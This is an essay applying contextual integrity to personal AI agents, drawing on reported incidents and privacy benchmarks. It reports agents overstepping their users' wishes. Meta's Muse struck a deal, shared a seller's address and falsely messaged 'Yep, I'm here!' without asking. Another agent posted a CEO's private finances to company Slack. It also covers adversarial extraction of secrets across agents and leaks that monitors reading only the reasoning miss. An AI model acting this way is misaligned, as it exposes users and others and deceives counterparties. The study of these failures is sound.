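# Contextual integrity and personal AI agents: when permitted information flows combine into a privacy violation

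## Contextual integrity and agents that read a user's accounts

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in a 2004 law review article and developed in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. On this theory, people keep their privacy when information about them moves only in the ways their social setting calls for. A personal agent is an AI system that reads a user's accounts, such as mail, calendar, chats and bank, and acts for the user. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes how such agents went from a hobby to a product category in under twelve months. By the autumn of 2026, a few people had publicly described how an agent revealed something the user had meant to keep private.

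One of them was Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology. In late September 2026 he listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Meta's new agent Muse deal with the buyers. Within a day, a buyer he did not know turned up outside his house late at night. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse had, without Robb's knowledge, struck a deal, given the buyer his home address for the pickup, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived.

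*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Robb later learned he had granted "always allow" permissions when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, and had put his pickup address in a template for the agent's replies to prospective buyers. He had assumed that the agent would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's response that Muse usually asks for permission. Even if so, that doesn't help a user who has chosen "always allow". For another item, Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. The address disclosure is harder to classify because Robb had supplied the address for buyers and had given the permission himself.

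### Nissenbaum's four theses

Nissenbaum set out the theory as four theses in a 2019 article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. The first is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, where a flow is the passage of that information from one party to another. This competes with two older ideas, privacy as secrecy, which implies that every disclosure reduces privacy, and privacy as control, which implies that any flow the person agrees to is acceptable.

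Robb's keyboard sale is hard for both accounts to explain. He wanted a buyer to learn his address, since somebody had to collect the keyboard, so the disclosure itself did him no harm. He also had control through a permission setting, and he used it. A defender of the control account can fairly reply that Robb misunderstood what he was granting and so never really exercised control. But that reply relies on what a seller could reasonably expect to happen after clicking to grant permission, and Nissenbaum's account starts from such expectations.

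Her second thesis is that a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the informational norms of its context. A context is a social domain, such as healthcare, work or friendship, with its own roles, purposes and norms. An informational norm is a rule about how information ought to flow in that context. Some of these norms are in statutes and professional codes, but many are customs that people notice only when someone breaks them. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to keep it from the patient's employer. The patient does not expect to hear about the doctor's drinking in return, though a friend who confided the same thing might. Because norms are about what people ought to do, a company can't show that a flow is appropriate just by showing that all its competitors allow it.

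Under the third thesis, a norm must specify five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the information type and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as with the subject's consent, in confidence, in exchange for payment or as required by law. A rule that leaves any parameter open stops producing sensible results. "Health data are sensitive" specifies only the information type. "Never share a person's location" would stop a bystander from telling an ambulance crew where to go.

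Under contextual integrity, consent is one possible transmission principle, and it has no special power over the others. A norm can forbid a flow that everyone involved has agreed to. For example, many places bar voters from showing their marked ballots to anyone else, even willingly, because people could buy or coerce votes if they could check them. A norm can also require a flow that nobody agreed to, as when a doctor must report certain infectious diseases to a health authority. This matters for agents because their makers rely heavily on permission screens to obtain users' consent.

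Norms can also be bad. Custom once told neighbors and police to treat violence in a marriage as the couple's own business, and that norm protected the violent spouse. A theory that stopped at the third thesis would have to side with it. So the fourth thesis asks whether the norms themselves deserve respect, and names the grounds on which to decide:

- the interests of the people whom the flow affects, including who gains and who pays;
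- ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech;
- the functions and purposes of the context.

Medical confidentiality does well on the last of these because it serves the purpose of medicine. Patients who fear exposure hold back symptoms, and doctors then treat them less effectively.

*Privacy in Context* turns all this into a procedure for judging a new practice. The analyst identifies the context, fills in the parameters, and compares the result with the norms already settled there. If the practice departs from one of those norms, the analyst records a prima facie violation, and whoever defends the practice has to justify it. The evaluation under the fourth thesis may still find the practice acceptable. Suppose a hospital network starts sending patients' records to any emergency department that asks, where previously the patient's own doctor had to approve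 each request. This departs from the old norm, but many people would accept it because an unconscious patient can't answer questions about allergies.

This procedure gives settled norms the benefit of the doubt because they are thought to carry some accumulated experience of what a context needs. Its weak point is the weighing, because Nissenbaum gives no formula for trading an interest against a value or a value against a purpose. Two careful people could follow the whole procedure on the same case and still disagree, though they would at least know which step they disagreed about.

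### How a personal agent works

Agents run on the same large language models as chatbots, Grantham-Philips explains, but the model runs in a loop, which lets an agent take steps while the user isn't looking. Products differ in detail. The usual sequence is this:

1. The user connects accounts. A screen asks whether the agent may read the mail, see the calendar and open the files, and the user clicks Allow, much as they would for a mileage tracker, in Heaton's comparison. The application then typically issues a token, a sort of digital key that the agent's software can present in place of a password.
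2. Something starts the loop: a request from the user, a schedule, an incoming message. The model writes a query, for example for next Thursday's calendar entries, and ordinary software passes it to the application.
3. The application sends back data, the tool return. This often holds more than the task needs. A query meant to find one free evening may bring back titles, places, guest lists and notes.
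4. The software places the tool return in the context window, the text that the model can read at once, next to the user's instructions and any earlier tool returns. Labels may mark which text came from where, but the model works on all of it together. A line from a bank statement and a line from a work chat can sit a few words apart.
5. The model writes another query, or it takes an action, such as sending a message, filling in a form or making a payment. Depending on the settings, the software asks the user first or goes straight ahead. An action that passes information to anyone other than the user is a disclosure.
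6. The software may save notes for later, the agent's stored memory, and put them into the context window for some future task, which brings problems of its own.

This sequence usually involves another party, the provider, which is the company that runs the agent and usually processes the user's data on its computers. Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer set aside for one user or task, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). So when a calendar application answers a query from Muse, the user's appointments reach a machine that Meta operates before the agent shares them with anyone.

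Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026. Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) describes an agent that requests access to a user's inbox, calendar, payment card and smart home accounts, and that sends email, books travel, negotiates bills and keeps working after the user closes the app. Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (better known as xAI) released Grok Bot a month earlier. xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents it as a team of agents with their own computer, which sign in to the tools a person already uses, remember conversations, and return to the user only when something needs approval. OpenAI has "dots", always-on helpers that work with ChatGPT and with workplace platforms such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

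Krebs on Security (2026), by contrast, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025, as designed to run locally on the user's own computer. This keeps the agent's files on that computer, but text still leaves it if the user has OpenClaw call a language model on a company's servers.

### The two incidents by the five parameters

In the Robb case, the information type is a home address, and the subjects are Robb and anybody who lives with him. The recipient is a buyer who had agreed to collect a keyboard. The sender is Muse, writing from Robb's account, though arguably Robb should count as the sender. These details are normal for a second-hand sale, since people give their addresses to strangers from Marketplace every day.

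This flow departs from the usual norm in its transmission principle. A seller usually gives out the address after agreeing to a deal, and knows that someone is coming. Here Muse sent the address under a standing permission, and Robb knew nothing about it. If Muse had shown Robb the offer and Robb had accepted it, sending the same message to the same buyer would have been appropriate.

That is a prima facie violation, and weighing its harms and benefits does little to justify it. Robb got a fright and the buyer wasted a trip. Robb told the Associated Press that it could have gone far worse if a stranger had turned up at "someone more vulnerable's house". Haggling over a keyboard is tedious, so handing it off is convenient, but most of that convenience would remain if the agent asked one confirming question. A defender of Muse might say that people will get used to hands-off selling and the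 norm will change. That may happen, and the theory allows for it, but the new norm would still have to be judged by whether it lets strangers trade as safely as the old one did.

"Yep, I'm here!" was a second flow, and its information type was Robb's whereabouts. The statement was false, which is mainly a violation of honesty. If it had been true, it would have revealed to a stranger at the door that Robb was at home, and Muse again did not ask whether Robb wanted to share that.

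Shane Mac's agent got a different parameter wrong, the recipient. Mac is the chief executive of a software company, and Business Insider published his account in October 2026. As Heaton retells it, Mac set up a "CFO" agent to write a monthly summary of his personal finances. The agent had read-only access to his bank accounts and was told to send the report only to Mac, in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat he shared with his agents. It sent the first report to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack instead.

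*Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a "monthly financial audit" by a Grok Bot that appeared on the company Slack under Mac's own name. It covered his home gym project in a barn in detail, including the septic tank drains. This happened because one of Mac's agents had a connection to his work Slack, and any connection he gave to one agent was open to all the others. The agents also shared one cloud computer, according to *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026). Read-only access limited what the agent could do to the bank account, but not where the account data could go afterwards.

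Here the subject is Mac, and the information type is his balance, savings and biggest expenses, as he had requested. The sender is the agent, posting as him. The recipient is wrong, because the agent sent the report to his colleagues instead of to him alone. This also violates the transmission principle, since Mac had specified in his instructions that only he should receive the report. The case is easy to judge under the fourth thesis, because the disclosure served no one's interests and no purpose of the workplace.

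The reaction of Mac's head of product illustrates how people read information flows. He saw the post and messaged Mac to say he thought Mac had meant to post the company's bank balance, which would have been ordinary in an executive channel. Changing only the subject of the information, from Mac to the company, would have made the post acceptable.

### Misdirected disclosure, aggregation and compositional inference

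After his agent's mistake, Mac disconnected it from everything, including Google, calendars, banking and payments. Robb cut Muse off from most of his apps, though he said he would consider letting it back in. Both men limited what their agents could learn, although the harm came from what the agents sent out. The precaution was sensible, but it blurs the worry about what an agent knows with the worry about what it discloses. Some of the reporting does the same. Sataua goes from the stranger outside Robb's house to the observation that agents work better the more they know about a user, and perhaps about the user's friends, family and colleagues. That observation is right and is a good reason for concern, but Robb's case is poor evidence for it, because Muse needed to know only one line of a template to cause the harm.

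An agent with access to several accounts can do at least three things with the information in them. It can make a misdirected disclosure by sending an item to someone who should not have it, or on terms that the norm does not allow. It can aggregate information from several contexts in one place. It can also make a compositional inference by combining two or more items to draw a conclusion that none of them supports alone.

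In an invented example, a woman's calendar has an entry every second Tuesday at nine that gives only a street address. A hospital charity has emailed her a fundraising letter, also sent to thousands of other people, which mentions in passing that the new cancer clinic has opened at that address. Neither item alone reveals anything about her health. Her agent checks the calendar for a free morning and then searches the inbox for an unpaid bill, which brings both items into its context window. This is aggregation, and it has happened even if the model doesn't connect the two.

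Suppose the model does connect them and, by compositional inference, the agent saves a note that the user is probably having cancer treatment. The inference might be wrong (she could be the clinic's accountant), and a mistaken note about cancer can also do harm. At this point, no acquaintance or colleague has learned anything. If the agent then declines a Tuesday meeting on her behalf and mentions the treatment to her manager, it discloses information that no application ever sent.

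Both of the autumn incidents, by contrast, are misdirected disclosures. Robb's involved a single address, which he had typed in himself. Mac's is a slightly less clear case. The shared connections gave the same agents access to both his bank and his workplace, which made the mistake possible, and a reader learns more from a month of expenses in one list than from any single payment. But everything in the report came from his personal accounts. None of it depended on combining the bank data with his mail or the company's chats, and the balance alone would have embarrassed him.

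Someone could also catch a misdirected disclosure before it goes out, because there is a specific message to check. A person or a second program can judge whether this recipient should get this information on these terms. Meta has built a similar check, called Sentinel. Techlicious reports that it reviews every internet request from Muse before it goes out, and that the user gets a notification before anything sensitive happens. Robb's address still reached the buyer, so a check of this kind is no guarantee.

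The case of the woman with the Tuesday appointments is much less clear. Her agent received an entry from her calendar and a letter from her mail, both with her permission. An inspector could fill in the five parameters for each flow and correctly find both in order. The model inferred the conclusion about her health by combining the entry and the letter, neither of which contained it. If the agent never repeats that conclusion, there may be no outgoing message to inspect.

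The five parameters describe one flow at a time. Nissenbaum recognized the problem of aggregation and argued that compiling information can move it out of the context it came from. But she mostly considered businesses and governments that compile information for their own purposes. A personal agent compiles information because the user has asked for help, and much of what it reads is about other people who wrote to the user and never chose the agent. The question is whether a theory applied to one flow at a time can explain a harm that arises only when an agent working for the user combines flows that were each permitted.

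## How harmless pieces of information combine into a sensitive conclusion

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story that the legal scholar Ruth Gavison passed on in 1980. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. A man then arrives and reveals that he was the first person to confess to the priest. A guest who has heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer.

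A priest says that the first person to confess to him had committed a murder, and a man says that he was the first person to confess to that priest. Neither remark alone reveals that the man committed a murder. The priest was perhaps talking too freely, but he named nobody, and the man admitted only to having gone to confession. Together, the two remarks identify the man as the murderer, and if everyone told the truth, that conclusion is certain.

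Nissenbaum compares the story to database matching, which alarmed privacy scholars in the 1980s. For example, an agency compares a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees to find people on both, who may be committing fraud. She calls such a finding higher-order data, meaning data derived from other data. A match is less conclusive than the guest's deduction, because someone might be on both lists if the job is badly paid or one list is out of date. Most of what an agent could infer about its user is similarly inconclusive.

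### The expense report

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an employee asks a personal assistant to process the week's expense report, and the agent queries four applications. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a lunch that matches it. A contact card identifies one Jason M. as a recruiter at a competitor. The search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses, which bar employees from leaving for a rival, are valid. No one has hacked anything or asked the agent about job hunting, but it concludes that the employee may be looking for a job with the competitor. It says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

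The agent had a fair reason to look at most of this information. To process the charge, it had to find out whether the lunch was business or private, and knowing who was there helped. The search history is much harder to justify, but even without it, a recruiter's card next to a lunch entry would have looked suspicious.

If the lunch was with Jason M., as the example implies, the agent can look him up and learn that the employee ate with a recruiter, much as the party guest learned who the first confessor was. Concluding that the employee is job hunting would still be a guess, because people also have lunch with recruiters who are their friends or to discuss hiring someone. The search about non-compete clauses makes job hunting more likely but doesn't prove it.

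Such guesses can improve quickly as clues accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a company's employees are looking for another job, and that an agent finds three clues about one employee: a recruiter among the contacts, a long lunch outside the office, and the search about non-compete clauses. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the clue is among people for whom the conclusion is true as among everyone else. Let the ratios be 3, 4 and 5, so that job hunters are five times as likely as their colleagues to have made that search. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49, and each clue multiplies the odds by its ratio, so the three clues together raise them to 60 to 49, or a chance of about 55%.

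| Clues the agent has | Odds of job hunting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Recruiter's card (3) | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Long lunch (4) | 4 to 49 | 8% |
| Search (5) | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| Lunch and search | 20 to 49 | 29% |
| All three | 60 to 49 | 55% |

A manager who learned only one of these things would have little reason to suspect anything, but all three together make it more likely than not that the employee is job hunting.

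The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more likely, either among job hunters or among everyone else. The restaurant charge and the calendar entry are not independent, because they record the same lunch. An agent that counted them as two clues would be overconfident, and if it guessed wrong, its message to the manager would read as fluently as a correct one.

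### Why a limit on each item is not enough

A cautious company might bar applications from returning anything that by itself raises the probability of a sensitive fact above 10%. All three clues would still be allowed. A lower threshold would offer limited protection, because many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Each of ten independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability to only 3% on its own, but together they would raise it to 54%. An inbox with thousands of messages could contain many such clues.

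If the clues are independent, a designer who knows how many items the agent will read can work out the worst case. When no clue's likelihood ratio exceeds r, n clues multiply the odds by at most rⁿ. Without independence, this bound can fail. Suppose two people each flip a coin to choose a bit, 0 or 1, and the secret is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only the first bit learns nothing about the secret, because the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of someone who sees only the second bit, but anyone who sees both knows the secret.

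In information theory, mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here each bit alone has zero mutual information with the secret, but the two together have one bit, which is the whole secret. So even the strictest cap on each item, zero mutual information, would not prevent the pair from revealing it. Personal data rarely fit this pattern exactly, but the street address in the calendar and the charity's letter about the new cancer clinic come fairly close.

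Limiting what each item reveals is not enough to limit what the whole set reveals. The limit must also account for how many items there are and how they depend on one another.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) derives such a bound for agents that work in a chain, where each agent combines the previous agent's output with private information of its own. If the mutual information between each agent's output and its own private information is at most ε, the last output of a chain of N agents can reveal at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε about all their private information together. The bound is 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. Earlier agents contribute more to the bound, and in a chain of five the first contributes 16ε while the last contributes ε.

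The doubling looks alarming, but it is looser than the theorem's own assumptions require. These are that the secrets are independent of one another, and that each agent knows about earlier secrets only through the output it received. Write O for an agent's output and S for its secret, and start from the end of the chain:

I(O_N ; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N ; S_N) + I(O_N ; S₁, …, S_N₋₁ | S_N)

The first term on the right is what the last output reveals about the last agent's own secret, which is at most ε. The second is what it reveals about the earlier secrets to someone who already knows the last one. This cannot exceed what the previous output revealed about them, because the last agent had no other source of information about those secrets. Under these assumptions, repeating the argument back to the start of the chain gives an upper bound of Nε, which grows by ε with each agent instead of roughly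 doubling. For five agents, the bound is 5ε instead of 31ε.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's experiments found that longer chains of agents leak more. In tests on medical exam questions with the model LLaMA-7B, the estimated average leakage of each agent's own secret rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. They read this as support for their theorem, but the theorem takes each agent's own leakage as given, so it cannot explain why that leakage grew. An adversary who tried to infer the secrets failed 42% of the time with two agents and 21% with five. When the researchers trained the agents with a penalty on leakage, the adversary's failure rates rose to 81% and 70%, while correct answers to harmless questions fell by six percentage points. The secrets in this test were technical items such as encoded private prompts and internal routing states, so the results are only a rough guide to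 leakage from mail and calendars.

The theorem's limit also covers any conclusion that follows from the agents' secrets. If the two coin flips were the secrets of two agents in the chain, the last output could reveal no more about their exclusive-or than about the pair. But the limit applies only to information the designer has marked as secret. In the expense report, the lunch, the recruiter's card and the search look like ordinary data. If nobody marks them as secret, the theorem doesn't limit what they reveal together about a job hunt.

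### Three conditions for a harmful combination

Qiao and colleagues are concerned with conclusions of exactly this kind. They call the danger tools orchestration privacy risk. The user's request must be harmless, and the agent must be able to fulfil it without stating the conclusion. A case then has to meet three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive, for example because it concerns someone's health, finances, legal troubles or job search.
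2. No single tool return supports the conclusion.
3. Some set of two or more tool returns does support it.

"Supports" here means supports with high confidence, as language models judge it using a fixed rubric. The 55% in the example above would probably not qualify, although a manager might well act on it, so the definition is narrower than what people ordinarily worry about. It also excludes many ordinary leaks. Shane Mac's case fails the second condition because his bank balance was already in the data from his bank. The definition doesn't cover who hears the conclusion or whether telling them breaks a norm, which are separate questions for contextual integrity.

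### TOP-Bench

To measure the risk, Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 synthetic cases. They first listed sensitive conclusions from 65 legal and policy sources. They split each conclusion into two to five fragments and put each fragment in a different tool's output, alongside information the task requires. Then they added irrelevant tools to bring the total to six tools, and generated a harmless request that requires all the outputs containing fragments.

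Limiting an agent to the information it needs is no defense in this construction, because the task requires every fragment. The test is whether the agent keeps the sensitive conclusion out of its answer.

Each model gets the request and descriptions of the six tools, and chooses which tools to use. It then receives their outputs and writes its answer. The researchers wrote these outputs into the case beforehand instead of calling live services, so two models that choose the same tools receive the same text. One language model judges whether the answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the conclusion, and another reviews those verdicts. People who checked a random 30% of the benchmark agreed with about 90% of the verdicts.

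In one case, a background review, the user wants to know whether an anonymized trail of records matches an identity check. The trail contains a coded marker, and the identity check comes with a legend that explains the code. Both models answered the user's question. GPT-5.4 reported that the two matched and added that no details of any underlying event were available. Qwen3-32B read the same data and explained that the marker indicated a "justice status", with custody and a court outcome.

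Across six models with reasoning switched off, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of them. GPT-5.4 leaked least, at 86.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro most, at 90.6%. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell in between. A combined score, the harmonic mean of the rates of completing the task and not leaking the conclusion, averaged 20.4 out of 100.

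Qiao and colleagues state that these TOP-Bench rates do not estimate how often this happens in real use. They built a hidden conclusion into every case, while many real errands may contain none. The leakage judge also receives only the conclusion and the answer, so its verdict does not depend on who will read the answer. An agent that tells a user something about her own health therefore scores as badly as one that tells her employer, even though it has disclosed nothing to anyone else.

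Some of the secrets are also trivial. In a case about routing support tickets, a model fails the test if it mentions the conclusion that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", though few people would feel exposed by this.

Leak rates stayed high when the test format changed. Two of the models leaked in 85.5% of cases when the researchers removed the irrelevant tools, and at the same rate when the model fetched tool results one at a time. In the one-third of cases whose wording overlapped least with the hidden conclusion, the six models' average leak rate was 82.3%.

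One might expect a conclusion to be safer when its fragments lie in more places. On TOP-Bench the opposite was true:

| Returns that hold a fragment | Tasks completed | Conclusion leaked | Cases in which all six models leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% | 137 of 250 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% | 192 of 250 |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% | 192 of 250 |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 209 of 250 |

Most of the rise comes between two and three returns. The models' choice of tools does not explain it, since their accuracy at choosing tools shows no matching trend. More fragments may make the conclusion more obvious. The rise may also occur because an answer has to mention every return the task needs, and each mention is another chance to reveal too much. Each row of the table covers different cases with different secrets, so comparing the rows cannot separate these explanations.

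### Reasoning, prompts and training

The researchers reran four of the models with reasoning switched on, so that each model wrote out its thinking before it answered. Leakage in the answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. The reasoning contained the conclusion in 82.4% of runs. In 440 of the 4,000 runs, the model stated the conclusion in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. That restraint is good, but the provider, and sometimes others, can still read the conclusion in the reasoning. In another 402 runs, the conclusion appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those leaks.

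Qiao and colleagues tested three instructions to the model. The first told it to report only what the explicit task needs. The second told it to stay within the task's recipient, purpose and context, and to put unneeded private details in general terms. The third invoked privacy law and policy. With reasoning off, none of them brought leakage below 86.7%. With reasoning on, they were considerably more effective. The first instruction reduced leakage to 69.8%, though task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. The third reduced leakage to 73.3%, with completion at 99.0%. A model apparently needs to reason before it can apply such instructions, though most cases still leaked.

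Their other remedy, TOP-Align, changes the model itself. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,500 examples of answers that complete the task without revealing the sensitive conclusion, then on 1,800 pairs of good and bad answers. Most of the bad answers leaked or overshared, but 386 were needless refusals, included so that the model would not learn to prevent leaks by refusing to help. On 500 new cases, leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, while task completion fell from 98.8% to 97.4%. The three instructions reduced leakage only to between 74% and 75% on the same cases.

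Training lowered the leak rate by fourteen points, which is a real gain, but rewriting the test cases to give fewer hints in their wording lowered it by about ten. Untrained Qwen3-32B leaked in 88.7% of the original cases and 78.4% of the new ones. The new cases also came from the same construction procedure as the training material, so the trained model may partly have learned that procedure's patterns. The researchers ran all of these tests with reasoning off, so it is unclear whether the benefits of training and reasoning would add up.

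Other safeguards work outside the model by controlling what data it may see or send. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that handle data, considers these safeguards and still lists compositional leakage as one of the two risks with the least protection.

### When someone is after the secret

In TOP-Bench, the user means no harm and the agent combines the pieces without being asked. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) instead studies an adversary who deliberately collects the pieces to learn a secret. The adversary questions several agents in turn, each of which guards one table of data. In the paper's main example, one table matches names to customer numbers, another lists what each customer bought, and a third contains insurance claims that link products to health conditions. By combining the three,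 the adversary learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. He is presumably checking himself for heart trouble, which none of the tables records.

The researchers wrote 119 scenarios of this sort, including combinations that expose something private and others that answer a legitimate question. A defense that refused everything would fail on the legitimate ones. The researchers gave the adversary a correct plan of what to ask, so the results come close to a worst case. The adversary always ran on Qwen3-32B, and the guarding agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

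In the baseline, each guarding agent reasoned step by step about its own table. In the theory-of-mind defense, each agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and refused if the next answer would complete a sensitive inference. In the collaborative defense, the agents shared their records of questions and answers, but not their tables, and voted on each new question. A single vote against blocked the question. The results table gives the share of sensitive inferences that the agents blocked, followed by the share of legitimate questions that the questioner could still answer.

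| Defense in Patil and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Collaborative vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Theory of mind blocked the most but made the agents too suspicious. The share of useful answers fell by about 12 points for Qwen3-32B and 13 for Gemini, though only two for GPT-5. With the vote, that share rose slightly above the baseline for all three models. The vote's advantage probably comes from the pooled record, since an agent that can see what the others have already told the questioner has less need to guess. Still, when the researchers paired each legitimate question with its sensitive counterpart, the vote got both right in only 53% to 62% of pairs.

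Both defenses were given a list of the combinations to protect, which a personal agent would not have. With only that list and a record of past questions, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of the sensitive inferences and lost no useful answers. Qwen3-32B blocked 29.8% with the same information, slightly fewer than it blocked without either. Nobody could write such a list for someone's inbox, because it would have to name in advance every pair of messages that might together reveal something sensitive.

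The two experiments also pose different difficulties. John's data are split across three places, and each guarding agent sees too little to notice the pattern. An agent with the user's mail and calendar in one context window can see the whole pattern and could leave it unstated, but on TOP-Bench it usually states it. Looking for a suspicious questioner would not help there, since the employee only wants an expense report and the manager never asked about job hunting. Patil and colleagues' approach of working out what the other party could conclude might carry over, if applied to whoever will read the answer. The closest thing Qiao and colleagues tried was an instruction to stay within the recipient, purpose and context of the task. With reasoning on, the models still leaked in 71.4% of cases.

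## What changes when an agent remembers

On TOP-Bench, the agent receives all the fragments within a single task. An agent with memory can also draw on a detail its user mentioned months earlier in an unrelated conversation, which the user may have forgotten mentioning.

### How an agent's memory works

An agent's memory consists of notes its software saves for later tasks, while the language model normally stays the same. Sometimes the user asks for a note ("remember that I'm a vegan"), and sometimes the model writes one unprompted. One of OpenAI's examples, from its web browser, is a note that the user regularly visits two named shops for specialty tea. The model can learn this from the user's browsing without being told.

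The software may then condense many notes into a summary. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of choosing what the model will see for a later task. Earlier systems searched the notes for ones relevant to the task. As context windows grew, many systems skipped the search and placed the notes at the start of every conversation. The agent then sees a note about the user's divorce while writing to the landlord. A search would leave out some of these notes, but it selects by topic, and a note can be on topic and still be inappropriate to share with the recipient.

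An agent may start with notes that were collected before it existed. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with context from the user's ChatGPT memory. So a worry someone typed to a chatbot that could only answer becomes available to an agent that can send messages. Connected accounts can also add to the memory. When Memory is on, OpenAI may use eligible information from connected Google apps to personalize ChatGPT, although some sensitive sources can block new memories.

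An agent also learns about people other than its user. Gear Live reports that one of Meta's examples for Muse is organizing a dinner and tracking the guests' dietary restrictions. If Muse stores those restrictions for the next dinner, it is also storing clues to the guests' health and religion.

### What a saved note leaves out

Suppose a woman writes to her brother, "I'm pregnant, please don't tell Mum yet." His agent reads the message and saves the note "The user's sister is pregnant." The note is accurate, but it omits most of the information needed to judge a later flow under contextual integrity.

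| Parameter | In the sister's message | In the saved note |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The sister | Missing |
| Recipient | Her brother | Missing |
| Subject | The sister | The sister |
| Information type | Pregnancy | Pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Missing |

Two weeks later, the brother asks the agent to arrange a birthday lunch for their mother. The agent sends her a proposed menu and adds that it left out soft cheese because of the pregnancy. If the sister had announced the news in the family's group chat, the agent could have saved the same note, and the same message would have been thoughtful. No model, however capable, can determine from the note alone whether she had announced it.

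An agent could infer that an early pregnancy is probably a secret. But many facts shared in confidence look ordinary, such as a plan to move house, and an agent that treated every note as a secret could never warn a restaurant about an allergy. An agent could also look up the original message, if it still exists and the agent still has access to it.

A note can also present a guess as a fact. Mireshghallah and colleagues used a template that was in OpenAI's system in September 2025. Its heading describes the memories as coming from past conversations and representing "factual and contextual knowledge about the user". Under that heading, a guess that the user is having cancer treatment would be listed as knowledge, alongside her name and address.

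### The CIMemories benchmark

Mireshghallah and colleagues, at Meta's research lab FAIR, built CIMemories to test whether models use such notes appropriately. They generated ten fictional people, with an average of 147 facts about each person's health, money, work, legal troubles and relationships. Each person has about 46 tasks, each a message to a particular recipient. Douglas Perry, for example, earns $72,000 and has mild high blood pressure. Of these two facts, a financial adviser needs only his income, and his doctor needs only his blood pressure.

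On average, a task needs about 7 of the facts, while about 84 would be inappropriate to share. The researchers excluded the rest from the scoring as ambiguous. GPT-5 labeled the facts by playing three kinds of people from well-known privacy surveys, ranging from very protective to unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only when all three agreed, so the violations should be clear. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and labels that match its own judgment may inflate its score.

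The models received all the facts at once and wrote five messages for each task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. This rule misses hints and may also miss needed facts that a message paraphrased.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
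| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 58% |

Qwen3-32B wrote about 230 messages for each person, and a fact counts as leaked if it appeared in even one message where it didn't belong. The 69% is therefore not the share of messages that contained a leak. Some of the leaks were serious. One message to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing license, and another to the human resources department included the case number of a divorce.

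Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between leaking less and sharing what the task needs. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it had the fewest leaks and the least complete messages. The other models fit it poorly. For example, GPT-5 shared nearly as many of the needed facts as Qwen3-32B but leaked far fewer unneeded ones.

Many errors were in which facts the agent shared within a relevant subject. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of the financial facts the office should not have had.

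### How leaks add up over 40 tasks

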